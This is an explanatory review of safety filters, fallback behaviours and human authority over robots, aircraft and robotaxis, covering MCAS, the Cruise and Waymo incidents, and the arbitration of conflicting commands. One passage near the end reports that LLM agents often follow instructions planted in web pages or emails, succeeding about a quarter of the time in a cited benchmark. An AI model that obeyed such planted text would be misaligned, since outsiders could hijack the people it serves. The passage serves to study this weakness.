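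Some machines can stop and wait. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) describes a filter for a remotely controlled robot that operates one device while avoiding its neighbour. In 11 of 12 test attempts, the robot automatically moved back when it approached the wrong device, and the operator reported no case of it operating that device. Zero failures in 12 attempts is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 22 percent. If the filter holds the robot in place, the operator has to resolve the situation, for example by requesting a manual return. This keeps the operator in charge, but it would not suit a machine that cannot safely wait, such as an aircraft in flight.

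### Early and gentle or late and abrupt

Even when a safe action exists, it isn't obvious which kind of filter leaves a person more control. In one case, the cart approaches an obstacle at 5 metres per second while the worker commands it to hold speed. A last-resort filter does nothing until the cart is 4.2 metres away, then brakes at the maximum of 3 metres per second squared. The CBF-QP with the one-second rule and a gain of 1 starts braking at 10 metres but never brakes harder than 1.84 metres per second squared. The last-resort filter leaves the worker in full control for over a second longer, but then takes all control away at once.

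*Safety with Agency* (2025) compares these approaches in a car-racing simulator, where drivers want to go as fast as they can without losing control. The 83 participants were in three groups, one driving without a filter, one with a last-resort filter, and one with a barrier-based filter that stays close to the driver's input.

The barrier-based filter needs no equations for the car's motion. A neural network learns in the simulator to estimate the safety margin that would remain if the driver took a given action in a given state and the safest known policy then took over. The filter uses this estimate to impose a barrier condition on the driver's steering and pedal inputs, changing them as little as it can. As with other barrier conditions, the corrections begin before the last moment.

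The study measured both how people drove and how they experienced the filter. The barrier-based filter compared with the alternatives as follows:

| | Compared with no filter | Compared with the last-resort filter |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Better | Maintained |
| Sense of agency | No loss found | Better |
| Comfort | No loss found | Better |
| Satisfaction | Better | Better |

These results support the view that how a system intervenes matters to people, as well as its effect on safety. The findings of no loss are weaker evidence than the improvements, because the study could have missed a moderate loss of agency. With about 28 drivers in each group, a standard test has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about three-quarters of a standard deviation, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The drivers also faced no physical danger. In addition, a learned estimate of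 safety does not by itself provide the guarantee of a verified barrier function.

### Two smaller studies of shared control

In shared control, a person and an automatic system steer the machine together. Many such systems average the two commands, which can be dangerous even if each command is safe. If a person steers left around a pillar and the automation steers right, the averaged command drives the machine straight into the pillar.

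Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026), in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, therefore apply the filter after the averaging. Their program, BarrierIK, converts the desired position of a robot's hand into joint angles that satisfy barrier constraints. They compared it with a program that ignored obstacles and one that only penalized getting close to them. In virtual reality, ten participants put three cubes in a basket using each program, with and without automatic steering assistance.

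One group of participants preferred to steer without assistance using the program that ignored obstacles, and the other preferred assistance combined with BarrierIK. Guler and colleagues suggest that the first group valued predictability. Assistance combined with BarrierIK had the highest average rating, but no pairwise difference in ratings was statistically significant. BarrierIK without assistance had the fewest collisions, so in this task the steering assistance did not make people safer.

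BarrierIK also shows that a constraint formulated as hard can still be violated in practice. In automatic tests without a person, the robot collided an average of 16.8 times per run in a scene with a shelf, compared with 19.3 for the penalty method. With moving obstacles, it collided slightly more often than the penalty method, 2.05 times against 1.55, but spent less time in contact. Guler and colleagues attribute the remaining violations to the discrete time steps and the solver's approximations.

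Sambhus, Ahmad and colleagues (2025), in *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance*, tested a four-legged robot among ten real obstacles. Their controller learns to predict the operator's joystick commands and plans its own contribution around them. Ten participants each completed two trials with manual control and two with shared control. The averages were:

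| | Manual control | Shared control |
|---|---|---|
| Operator effort (mean squared command) | 0.249 | 0.122 |
| Share of time using the joystick | 88% | 42% |
| Time to reach the goal | 24.6 s | 26.4 s |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle's centre | 0.45 m | 0.44 m |
| Time within the 0.5-metre safety distance | 1.5 s | 1.8 s |

Shared control cut the operators' effort by 51 percent, and nine of the ten participants said they would prefer it for long periods of work. But neither safety measure differed significantly. The robot never collided in either mode, so the task may have been too easy to show a difference.

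Each participant's fifth trial included ropes that the robot's laser scanner could not detect, and all ten participants still reached the goal without a collision. Proponents of the fifth view have cases like this in mind, where the person can see an obstacle that the controller cannot detect.

The controller achieved this by following a weighted average of the operator's command and its own. Its own command normally counted for 30 percent, and for only 10 percent whenever the operator moved the joystick. If both commands were limited to 0.4 metres per second, the controller could reduce an operator's full-speed command only to 0.9 × 0.4 − 0.1 × 0.4, or 0.32 metres per second, so it could not have stopped a determined operator from hitting an obstacle. Sambhus and colleagues also added slack variables to the barrier constraints because human commands could make the program infeasible, and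 they acknowledge that their method does not guarantee collision avoidance.

In simulations that varied the operator's skill, the assistance did improve safety. An operator who chose almost perfectly but looked only one step ahead came too close to an obstacle in all ten runs without shared control and in none with it. With a very erratic operator, the robot reached the goal in time in five of ten runs without shared control and in all ten with it. The safety benefit may therefore depend on how much help the operator needs.

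### Constraining the assistance instead of the person

Another way to protect the operator's authority is to leave the human command alone and filter only the automation's contribution. Uzun and Yildiz introduced arbitration control barrier functions for this purpose in 2025. The machine receives the sum of two commands:

u = y_h + y_a

Here y_h comes from the human and y_a from the automatic assistance. The quadratic program finds the value of y_a closest to what the assistance system proposes, subject to the barrier constraints. A function b counts as an arbitration CBF only if it meets the barrier condition when the assistance is zero:

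ḃ(x, y_a = 0) ≥ −α(b(x))

Here α(b) increases with the margin b and plays the same role as γh in the CBF-QP. Since y_a = 0 satisfies every constraint by definition, the program always has a solution. In the worst case, the controller switches the assistance off and the pilot flies alone.

Keeping zero assistance available solves the feasibility problem by assuming that the person alone can keep the machine safe. When the cart is 6 metres from an obstacle and moving at 5 metres per second, a gain of 3 requires it to brake at 2 metres per second squared or more. If the driver is already braking that hard, the constraint permits zero assistance. If the driver has fallen asleep, zero assistance violates the constraint, so the obstacle margin is not a valid arbitration CBF. Removing assistance is also unsafe if the machine is unstable without automatic control, or if the assistance has already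 brought it to a state from which the person cannot recover.

Uzun and Yildiz state this assumption explicitly. Their proof requires the aircraft and pilot together to be stable, which they justify by assuming a well-trained pilot. In their example, a separate feedback controller continues to stabilize the aircraft when the assistance is switched off.

Their 2026 work addresses a flaw in the earlier version. That version kept the pilot's workload within limits that it updated from the aircraft's actual motion. If faulty assistance gradually pushed the aircraft off course, the limits moved with it, and the controller continued to permit the faulty assistance. The new version simulates how the aircraft would move with the pilot alone and bases the limits on that. An additional constraint keeps the real aircraft close to this baseline:

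eᵀWe ≤ η²

where e is the difference between the actual and simulated states, W is a matrix computed from the model, and η sets the permitted deviation.

The method was tested in simulations of an F-16 in which a mathematical model of the pilot had to follow a changing pitch angle. The table shows how the assistance changed the tracking error compared with the pilot alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
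|---|---|---|
| Working correctly | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Slowly drifting | +13.8% | +0.9% |
| Frozen at one value | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Acting in the wrong direction | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter prevented most of the harm from faulty assistance, but it also removed more than half the benefit of assistance that worked. That loss is partly deliberate, because Uzun and Yildiz set a lower limit on workload as well as an upper one, to keep pilots busy enough to remain aware of the situation. A larger η would allow both good and bad assistance to have more effect.

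The same formula modeled the pilot in both the aircraft and the baseline, so the two matched exactly. A real pilot whose reactions differ from the formula would drift from the baseline even without assistance, and the proof doesn't cover that error.

### Hard and soft limits in airliners

This dispute has the longest practical history in airliners. Their flight computers can keep the aircraft within its flight envelope, the range of speeds, angles and loads in which it stays controllable and structurally sound. According to Airbus (2023), the normal control mode of its aircraft prevents them from flying too fast or too slowly, and limits the angle at which the wing meets the air, the pitch and bank angles, and the load on the structure.

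Airbus uses hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed in this mode. Boeing uses soft limits on its computer-controlled airliners. According to the magazine Airways, the pilot receives warnings and feels more resistance in the controls near the edge of the envelope, but can push past it in an emergency. Flight Deck Friend's *Boeing versus Airbus* traces this to Boeing's principle that the pilot has final authority.

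Evans (1999), in *Safety in Avionics*, illustrates the arguments with the load limit of 2.5 g, or 2.5 times the normal force of gravity. The aircraft's structure has a safety factor of 50 percent, so it should withstand about 3.8 g. Ron Rogers, an Airbus pilot who worked for a pilots' union, argued that a pilot about to hit a mountain should be able to use this reserve, because the crash would do more damage than the extra load. He proposed a button that would allow another half g with each press, up to 3.5 g.

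An aircraft flying at 150 metres per second and descending at an angle of 10 degrees loses roughly 23 metres of height while levelling out at 2.5 g, and roughly 14 metres at 3.5 g. The button could therefore reduce the height loss by about 9 metres, which could save the aircraft. Evans reports that about 30 metres separates survival from death in most accidents in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground.

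John Lauber, then head of an Airbus safety office, replied that the extra half g could turn the beginning of a stall into a full one. A wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed, so pulling 2.5 g requires at least 1.58 times the normal stalling speed, and 3 g requires 1.73 times. At 1.6 times the stalling speed, a pilot who pressed the button and tried to pull 3 g would lose lift instead of gaining it. Lauber also noted that airlines had no data on which to base training for the button. With hard limits, a pilot can pull the stick all the way back at once, and the computers find the best angle, retract the speed brakes and apply full thrust.

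Both sides could draw on the same incident. In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747 fell more than 9,000 metres over the Pacific, and its crew pulled about 5 g while recovering. The forces tore parts off the tail, but the aircraft landed. Rogers's side saw this as proof that pilots sometimes need to exceed the limits. Lauber replied that Airbus's protections would have prevented the fall by giving up altitude to maintain speed. Neither argument establishes what should happen in an emergency the designers did not foresee, and Lauber conceded that such emergencies probably exist.

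Accident statistics don't show whether hard limits are safer than soft ones either. Airbus reports 89 percent fewer loss-of-control accidents for the latest generation of airliners with envelope protection, but it includes Boeing's 777 and 787, which have soft limits, in that group. Newer aircraft also differ from older ones in other ways. The figure therefore supports envelope protection in general more than it supports hard limits. An industry safety recommendation, SKYbrary's *SE040*, accepts either hard or soft limits for new designs.

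Even hard limits do not always apply. Airbus's protections remain after any single system failure, but certain combinations of failures can remove some or all of them. Airbus (2023) explains that the aircraft then changes from "normal law" to "alternate law", and the pilots have to keep some of the limits in mind themselves. So the pilots regain authority when systems have already failed. Since 2020, Airbus has added more alerts and protections to alternate law.

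### Automation acting on a false reading

Such a change of mode helps only if the computers detect the failure, and those on the Boeing 737 MAX did not. The aircraft's Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was designed to push the nose down when the wing met the air at too steep an angle. In October 2018 in Indonesia and March 2019 in Ethiopia, a sensor falsely indicated such an angle. MCAS pushed the nose down repeatedly, and both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people. Uzun and Yildiz cite these accidents as an example of what can happen when automation has fixed authority and receives faulty data.

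MCAS added its own command, as the assistance does in an arbitration CBF, rather than filtering the pilots' commands. The Indonesian investigation found that MCAS relied on a single sensor and that the pilots' manuals did not describe it. The pilots could counteract each movement with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS soon acted again. They could also cut off the electric motor that MCAS used. The day before the crash, a different crew on the Indonesian aircraft had cut off the motor when the same fault occurred, and had landed safely.

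The Ethiopian crew also used the cut-off switches, as they were permitted to. By then the aircraft was flying so fast, and was so far out of balance, that they could not correct it with the backup hand wheel, so switching the automation off no longer made the aircraft safe.

An arbitration filter would need reliable data to prevent such an accident. In the F-16 simulations, Uzun and Yildiz corrupted only the assistance command, and the filter still received the aircraft's true state. A filter that relied on the same faulty sensor as MCAS could have treated the nose-down command as correct. Since Boeing's redesign, MCAS compares two sensors, acts only once each time they indicate too steep an angle, and can never push the nose down harder than the pilots can counteract by pulling back on the control column.

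## Do guarantees and fallbacks hold outside the model?

MCAS responded as designed to the angle of attack its sensor reported, but the reading was wrong. Barrier functions and shields have the same weakness, because their proofs apply to a model of the machine and its surroundings. Both sides of this dispute accept that a guarantee can fail when the assumptions behind its proof are false, but they disagree about how often that happens in ordinary use and how designers should prepare for it.

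Proponents of the first two views expect such failures to be rare and traceable. If a machine with a verified controller does harm, investigators should find a false premise, such as a wrong friction value, that engineers can correct. Proponents of relaxing or ranking constraints expect situations that nobody listed to keep arising. They expect a fixed fallback to sometimes be the most harmful option available, so they think the controller needs a way to compare bad options. As a fleet gains experience, new causes of failure should become rarer if the first group is right, but keep appearing if the second is.

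### What the proofs assume

Garg and colleagues show how a barrier function can allow for errors of known size. Suppose the estimated state x̂ is never further than ε from the true state, and h changes by at most l for each unit of distance between two states. The true margin is then at least h(x̂) − lε, so the machine is safe as long as the controller keeps

h(x̂) ≥ lε

A disturbance such as wind also matters. If it can change the machine's motion by at most γ, it can make h fall faster than predicted by at most lγ, and the barrier condition has to be stricter by that amount:

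predicted ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) + lγ

If the cart measures its speed exactly but its estimate of the gap to an obstacle may be off by 0.2 metres, it has to keep an extra 0.2 metres. These formulas cover errors in quantities that the model includes. If the sensor misses a person altogether, the model doesn't include the gap to that person, so no value of ε helps.

A premise can also become false during operation. In the icy-road simulations by Kim, Okamoto and colleagues, full braking was a valid backup policy on the dry road. A car that brakes with all its tyres from 10 metres per second needs about 5 metres to stop there, but about 20 metres on ice with a quarter of the friction. The controller had no information about the lower friction until the car was already on the ice. In a test with six fixed obstacle layouts, none of the four filters whose only fallback was braking passed at more than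 2.75 metres per second, whereas the policy library passed at 10, the highest speed tested.

The library's own guarantees also depend on perception, where the best-documented robotaxi failure began. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues assume that another system has already built a cautious map of the safe area, and their analysis does not cover certifying that system.

### When a stop counts as safe

The usual fallback for driverless cars is a "minimal risk condition", a stable, stopped state that the car enters to reduce the risk of a crash when it cannot or should not continue its trip. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, points out that, despite the name, the risk need not be minimal in any objective sense, and that SAE J3016, the engineering document that defines the term, explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

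The robotaxi company Cruise had several ways of reaching such a state. Cruise (2024) published an investigation that includes its scale of degraded states, which it used when a car's equipment malfunctioned:

| Degraded state | Condition of the car | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless malfunction | Continue normally, with service later |
| 2 | Tolerable malfunction in a safety system | Finish the trip under stricter limits, then return for repair |
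| 3 | Reduced driving performance | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow gradually while steering out of risky places such as intersections |
| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Stop quickly in the current lane |

This resembles a small library of fallback policies, but the car's remaining abilities determine which one is used. The scale does not cover a car whose equipment works perfectly, even if the car's model of its surroundings is badly wrong.

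A stopped car counts as being in a backup set if it can stay where it is, which depends on its surroundings as much as on its brakes. A car stopped on a railway crossing or in front of an ambulance counts as safe only if the designer left trains and ambulances out of the constraints.

### The Cruise collision of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car hit her at 8.3 metres per second, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 3.4 metres per second.

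The engineering consultancy Exponent reconstructed the causes for Cruise. The car software's response to a collision depended partly on where the impact occurred. A frontal impact with a pedestrian should have led to an emergency stop, but the software inferred a side impact and selected a stop in the outermost lane instead. Just before the impact, the laser sensors supplying the collision detector had only the pedestrian's raised leg in view, and the tracking data wrongly placed her beside the car.

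The pullover depended on a second error, a map that mislabelled the edge of the car's lane. The car was already in the outermost lane, so it had no reason to move. During the pullover, the software briefly detected the pedestrian's legs in a side camera's view but did not classify or track them. The car stopped only because one wheel had turned by a different amount from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction. Koopman notes that the car could otherwise have dragged her for up to 30 metres.

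Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The pullover would have been reasonable in the situation the software had inferred. Proponents of verified controllers predict this kind of failure, in which investigators can identify the false premise. Cruise also made the kind of repair those proponents expect. According to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, it recalled the software in 950 cars because a car might pull over after a collision "instead of remaining stationary".

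However, the designers had not taken the false premise seriously. Koopman reports that Cruise staff called it an "insane hypothetical" to expect the car to track a pedestrian through such an accident. If designers dismiss a scenario, they are unlikely to include it in the model behind a proof.

The accident is only indirect evidence about shields and CBF controllers. Much of Exponent's analysis is redacted, and the public parts describe neither. The pullover was a fallback policy, but the public parts don't show that it met the definition of a backup policy. A worst-case shield might have prevented the dragging if its model had included a person under the car. The poor sensor data would then have been consistent with the person being either beside or under the car, and only staying put was safe in both cases. A shield whose model left out a person under the car could have permitted the pullover.

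Ranked rules would not have avoided the problem either. A planner that ranked human safety first would still have pulled over if its model contained nobody under the car. The case supports the critics' claim that models omit important situations, but not their remedy, because relaxing or ranking constraints helps only when the controller detects a conflict.

Koopman proposes that after a detected collision, the car should stay still until it has established where every vulnerable road user is, and that a short pause for remote staff is worth the disruption to traffic. Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, when it was already pulling over. If it had stayed still for ten seconds, they would at least have been connected before it moved. Koopman suggests that earlier criticism of stranded Cruise cars blocking streets may have encouraged the company to make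 its cars move out of the way quickly.

The first seconds also show how quickly a safe action can disappear. The pedestrian landed in the car's lane 0.78 seconds before impact, when the car was 6.55 metres from the point where it hit her. Exponent calculated that this was the last moment when a braking command could have avoided contact. The car sent one about half a second later. Exponent also concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided the collision, but Koopman replies that fast reactions are supposed to be one of a robotaxi's advantages.

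### The San Francisco power cut of December 2025

Two years later, robotaxis in the same city failed in the opposite way, by waiting. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The staff send advice but do not drive the car, which normally proceeds once it has the advice (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025).

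Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some stood in the road while they waited. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Waymo's data listed 1,593 stoppages in the affected area and that just over 800 of its cars entered the area between noon and 11 p.m., an average of about two stoppages per car. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) mentions over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count stoppages rather than cars.

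SFCTA says people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually in at least 63 cases. At least three cars directly hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that emergency personnel once waited on hold for 53 minutes.

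Waiting for an answer is a reasonable fallback for one car on an ordinary day, but it becomes a problem when many cars depend on the same staff. Suppose ten people answer requests and each request takes 30 seconds, so they can handle 20 a minute. If a power cut raises demand from 5 requests a minute to 25, the queue grows by 5 cars every minute. After an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 15 minutes to reach the front. These figures are invented, since Waymo declined to disclose how many remote operators it has. A safety argument that considers one car at a time rests on the assumption that answers come quickly, so it doesn't account for this delay.

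Stanford CIS observed that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking other robotaxis. A car with permission to go may therefore still be stuck behind one without it. Stanford CIS added that such gridlock may be hard to clear if the driving software and the remote staff both treat each car as independent.

Waymo's system is not known to be a shield or a CBF controller, but asking for confirmation resembles pre-shielding, as if "proceed" were left off the list of safe actions until a person added it. The outage is good evidence that stopping can itself be a hazard, as critics of fixed fallbacks predict. It also shows a risk in the fifth view, which relies on human judgement, because the person who was supposed to help was unavailable when needed. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser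 to the US road safety regulator, says that remote operations should have their own backup for catastrophic failures.

Proponents of verified fallbacks can reply that the cause was again a specific premise, in this case that staff would answer quickly, and that Waymo could correct it. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. It now gives its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests, but it also leaves safety to the software alone in any case where a person would have told the car to wait. Waymo didn't report in its account how common those cases were.

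Neither moving nor waiting is therefore a safe default, since Cruise's car should have waited and many of Waymo's should have moved. A controller that chooses between the two would do better than a fixed rule, but only if it identifies the situation correctly, which Cruise's software failed to do.

### Stoppages in 2026

Similar incidents continued as robotaxi services grew. In July 2026, Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in San Francisco ran out of battery and blocked traffic for hours, according to *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026). Their stopped state was not a backup set, because an idling car uses power and eventually cannot move. A model would have to include battery charge, as well as position and speed, to reveal this problem.

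*Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (Slashdot, November 2026) relayed a local report of cars that stopped during heavy flooding, up to three feet deep in places. Stopping short of water that deep can be the right decision, so a count of stalled cars would include both good stops and bad ones.

The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars, by then in 15 US cities, keep encountering situations for which they have no script. This fits the prediction that new causes will keep appearing, but a fleet expanding into new cities will encounter new situations even if it encounters fewer over time in the cities where it already operates. Separating the two effects would require comparing the number of new causes per mile in the same city over several years.

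### A fallback that has worked

The strongest case for a fallback in real use is the automatic ground collision avoidance system that the US Air Force began installing in its F-16 fighters in 2014. It is also the closest of these systems to view two. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares that path with a digital map of the terrain. If the pilot does nothing and the predicted path is about to touch the ground, the system takes over and flies the manoeuvre. It is a last-resort switching filter that simulates a recovery, much like the test behind a backup CBF, but it does not solve a CBF-QP.

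The system has been credited with saving at least ten pilots. In 2016, it recovered an F-16 over Arizona after a student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn. This case is unusually good evidence that the system prevented a crash, because an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up. When the pilot is awake, it is harder to know whether the aircraft would have crashed without the system.

A conscious pilot can override the system, which protects against a false alarm but also lets a mistaken pilot cancel a necessary recovery. The system also depends on knowing the aircraft's position and on a terrain map, which does not show other aircraft. The system's success shows that a simulated fallback can work outside the laboratory when the hazard is well mapped and does not move, but hazards on a city street move and are not well mapped.

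### Short tests on real machines

Experiments with real CBF controllers should be more direct evidence than robotaxi incidents, but the tests described so far are small. Kim, Okamoto and colleagues drove a wheeled robot for three minutes among three walking people, in an area about 4 by 3 metres. The controller could choose from 50 fallback policies. A motion-capture system supplied the positions of the robot and the people, which removed most of the perception problem that was decisive in the Cruise crash. In a second test, a real drone avoided simulated moving obstacles.

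The results for the wheeled robot include its smallest distance to a person over the whole run, but not how many times the controller found no usable policy and had to apply its contingency control, which has no guarantee. Two controllers could have the same smallest distance even if one came close to infeasibility once and the other a hundred times. The test shows that the method runs in real time on a physical robot, but it gives no estimate of how often the guarantee would lapse in a hospital corridor.

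The tests of the switching robot and of the humanoid robot in the cabinet do not provide such an estimate either. The operators provoked the filter on purpose in both tests, so the results do not show how often it would have to intervene during ordinary work.

The simulations of the policy library do not fill the gap, because their failure rates combine collisions with infeasible programs.

### What incidents cannot show, and what data could

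A single incident is enough to refute a claim that a failure cannot happen, but it is weak evidence of how often the failure happens. Cruise described the October 2023 accident as its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles. If such injuries occur at a constant average rate, a first injury after five million miles is consistent with a rate anywhere from one per 1.4 million miles to one per 200 million.

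Incidents are also a biased sample, because a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance makes the news, while one that stops for a good reason and moves on a minute later usually does not. An incident also doesn't show whether another design would have done better. Investigators can replay the recorded situation with a different controller, but the replay needs a model of how other people would have reacted, and that model may be wrong too.

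Better evidence would start with a record of every fallback activation, including those that ended well. Each entry would give the cause of the activation, the duration of the stop, the outcome and any assumption that had failed. For CBF controllers, the log should also include each infeasible optimization problem and whether a safe action still existed. Dividing these counts by hours or miles of operation would give the missing rates. To show with 95 percent confidence that a fallback causes harm in fewer than one in 10,000 activations, a company would need about 30,000 activations without harm.

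Comparing two fallbacks would require a trial that randomly assigns one to each car, limited to situations where both seem acceptable. If one led to a long obstruction in 1 percent of activations and the other in 0.5 percent, a standard test would need about 4,700 activations of each to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.

The same records could test the central prediction about new causes. Alan Turing and I. J. Good's estimator predicts how often new causes will appear from the share of past events whose cause has occurred exactly once. If 40 of 1,000 activations had such a cause, about 4 percent of the next activations should have a new one. If this share falls toward zero while a fleet works in the same area, that would support the proponents of verified controllers. If it levels off well above zero, their list of premises will never be complete, and the machine needs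 a rule for situations the list doesn't cover.

Companies already hold some of this data. Waymo declined to tell San Francisco's supervisors how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at a regulatory hearing the company also refused to disclose the number of stoppages, calling it a trade secret, and that a judge reprimanded it for this. San Francisco says in a filing published by SFMTA, its transport agency, that the city's own records cannot fully show how the stalled cars affected the emergency response.

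## What a controller can do when people give contradictory commands

A safety filter can leave a machine stuck even when its model is accurate and its constraints are compatible. This can happen when two people give different commands, because the CBF-QP accepts only one command and its constraints do not determine whose to use.

Some think a safety constraint is enough, because the filter keeps the machine safe while people resolve their disagreement. Others think the controller needs a model of authority that records who may command what, and in which circumstances.

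### Two safe commands and a stationary robot

A robot is driving toward a round pillar, and its centre must stay at least 1 metre from the pillar's centre. It is now 3 metres away, so the gap is 2 metres. Suppose the robot can change its velocity instantly. One person commands it to move forward at 1 metre per second and left at 1 metre per second, written (1, 1). Another commands (1, −1), forward and right. The barrier function is the gap, and the gain is 1 per second.

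Either command alone would pass the filter unchanged at every step, and the robot would clear the limit by 1.1 metres. But averaging the two, as many shared-control systems do, gives

½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (1, 0)

The average command points straight at the pillar. On this line, the barrier condition limits the robot's forward speed in metres per second to the gap in metres. The robot drives at full speed for one second, until the gap is 1 metre, then slows down over the next three seconds until the gap is 5 centimetres and it has almost stopped. Filtering after averaging, as Guler and colleagues do, prevents a collision but still leaves the robot stuck in front of the pillar.

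Tan and Dimarogonas, in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, analyse standstills of this kind. When one constraint is active, the output of a CBF-QP has the form

u = u_nom + λd

where d describes how the input enters the constraint and λ is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier. In the example, d is (−1, 0), and λ rises to 1 as the gap closes. The correction then cancels the command exactly. Tan and Dimarogonas modify a related program, which steers toward a goal, so that no unwanted standstill remains in the interior of the safe set. They also remove one type of standstill on its boundary, but another type can remain. Their program has a single goal and no human commanders.

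If the robot starts moving again, the reason may be unrelated to what either person wants. If it stands 1 centimetre to the left of the line, the filtered command takes it around the left side of the pillar in about five seconds. If the obstacle were a long shelf instead, the robot would stay where it was.

### Too many permitted inputs

The two commanders' problem is the opposite of infeasibility, because the constraints permit both commands and many others.

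| Situation | Inputs that meet every constraint | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| The program is infeasible | None | Which constraint yields |
| One command breaks a constraint | Some, but not the command | Nothing, since the filter takes the nearest permitted input |
| Two safe commands conflict | Many, including both commands | Whose command counts |

The remedies for infeasibility therefore do not help. Raising the gain to 4 would only let the robot drive at full speed until the gap was 0.25 metres. An alarm for infeasible programs would never go off, because the program has a solution throughout. A shield would have the same problem, since its list of safe actions would include both "left" and "right".

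A designer could add a constraint that breaks the tie, such as "always pass obstacles on the right". Traffic rules do this for drivers who meet on a narrow road, and they are the best argument that constraints can be enough. But the rule would send the robot right even when one of the two people knew the floor there was wet.

The alternative is an arbiter, a component that selects one command before the filter acts. Airbus's fly-by-wire airliners provide a working example. Their computers add the two pilots' sidestick inputs, so equal and opposite inputs cancel. The aircraft warns the pilots when both are using their sidesticks, and either pilot can take sole control by holding down a button. The flight-envelope limits still apply to whichever pilot has control.

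This arrangement meets part of each side's case. The filter's proof does not depend on the arbiter, because the filter checks every command the arbiter selects. A mistake about authority can then send the robot around the wrong side of the pillar, but not into it. The remaining question is how the arbiter should choose. Suppose that an operator wants the robot to go left and a supervisor wants it to go right:

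| Scheme | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Fixed priority by role | Goes right, because supervisors outrank operators |
| Authority limited by task, place and time | Goes left if it is in the operator's loading bay during the operator's shift |
| Weighted soft constraints, 0.6 for the operator and 0.4 for the supervisor | Receives a combined command with a leftward speed of 0.2 metres per second |
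| Confirmation | Slows down and asks both people which way to go |
| Refusal with reasons | Declines to go right and reports that the floor there is wet |

### Roles and limited authority

A fixed priority is quick, predictable and easy to audit. But it can't resolve a conflict between two people with the same role, and the person with the higher rank may know less about the situation. It also works only if the machine can tell who gave each command, which is easy with two joysticks but harder with voices or text.

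Assistants built on language models have the same problem. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of assistants designed for one user that began to involve other people. The standard chat format has a single "user" role, and in some cited cases the assistant treated a bystander's speech as the user's own. The review cannot show how common such failures are because it includes only studies that documented or argued for a specific risk.

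*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) describes instruction hierarchies, the software version of priority by role. Developers train a language model to give more weight to instructions marked as trusted than to text from a web page or an email, but models do not reliably keep the two apart. In a benchmark of 1,054 cases that Syed and colleagues cite, planted instructions succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent built on GPT-4, which is now an old model. If an outsider can imitate a trusted source, a ranking of roles gives the outsider's commands the same priority as that source's.

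Limited authority replaces the single ranking with narrower permissions. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Single-Agent Robotics*, propose such a scheme for fleets in which one robot can ask another for help, for example to open a secured door. They separate four questions:

- **Request:** May this robot ask for the action?
- **Execution:** May the other robot carry it out under its own rules?
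- **Override:** May the request displace what the other robot is already doing? The possible answers are never, with soft priority, by hard preemption, or only in an emergency.
- **Audit:** Who must receive a record of it?

Permission to ask does not include permission to command. If robot A may instruct B, and B may instruct C, A still needs separate permission to instruct C. Permissions can expire when the task ends, and a person can revoke them.

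Applied to people, the scheme would let a passenger choose a car's destination but not its following distance. In the design by Qin and colleagues, a revocation takes effect at the next request and does not interrupt an action already under way. This would need to change for dangerous machines. If a supervisor revokes an operator's authority because the robot is moving toward someone, the robot has to stop immediately.

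Qin and colleagues tested their architecture in multi-robot scenarios against designs that split each robot into several software agents. Their architecture had fewer authority conflicts and policy violations in every scenario, and it contained failures better. But the requests came from robots, not from people who disagreed. The comparison also covers the whole architecture, so it does not isolate the effect of limiting authority. The tests of safety filters with human operators described earlier each had only one person at the controls, so they do not cover disagreement between people either.

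### Weights and their side effects

Treating commands as weighted soft constraints avoids having to declare a winner. The arbiter could choose the input u that minimizes

w‖u − u_A‖² + (1 − w)‖u − u_B‖²

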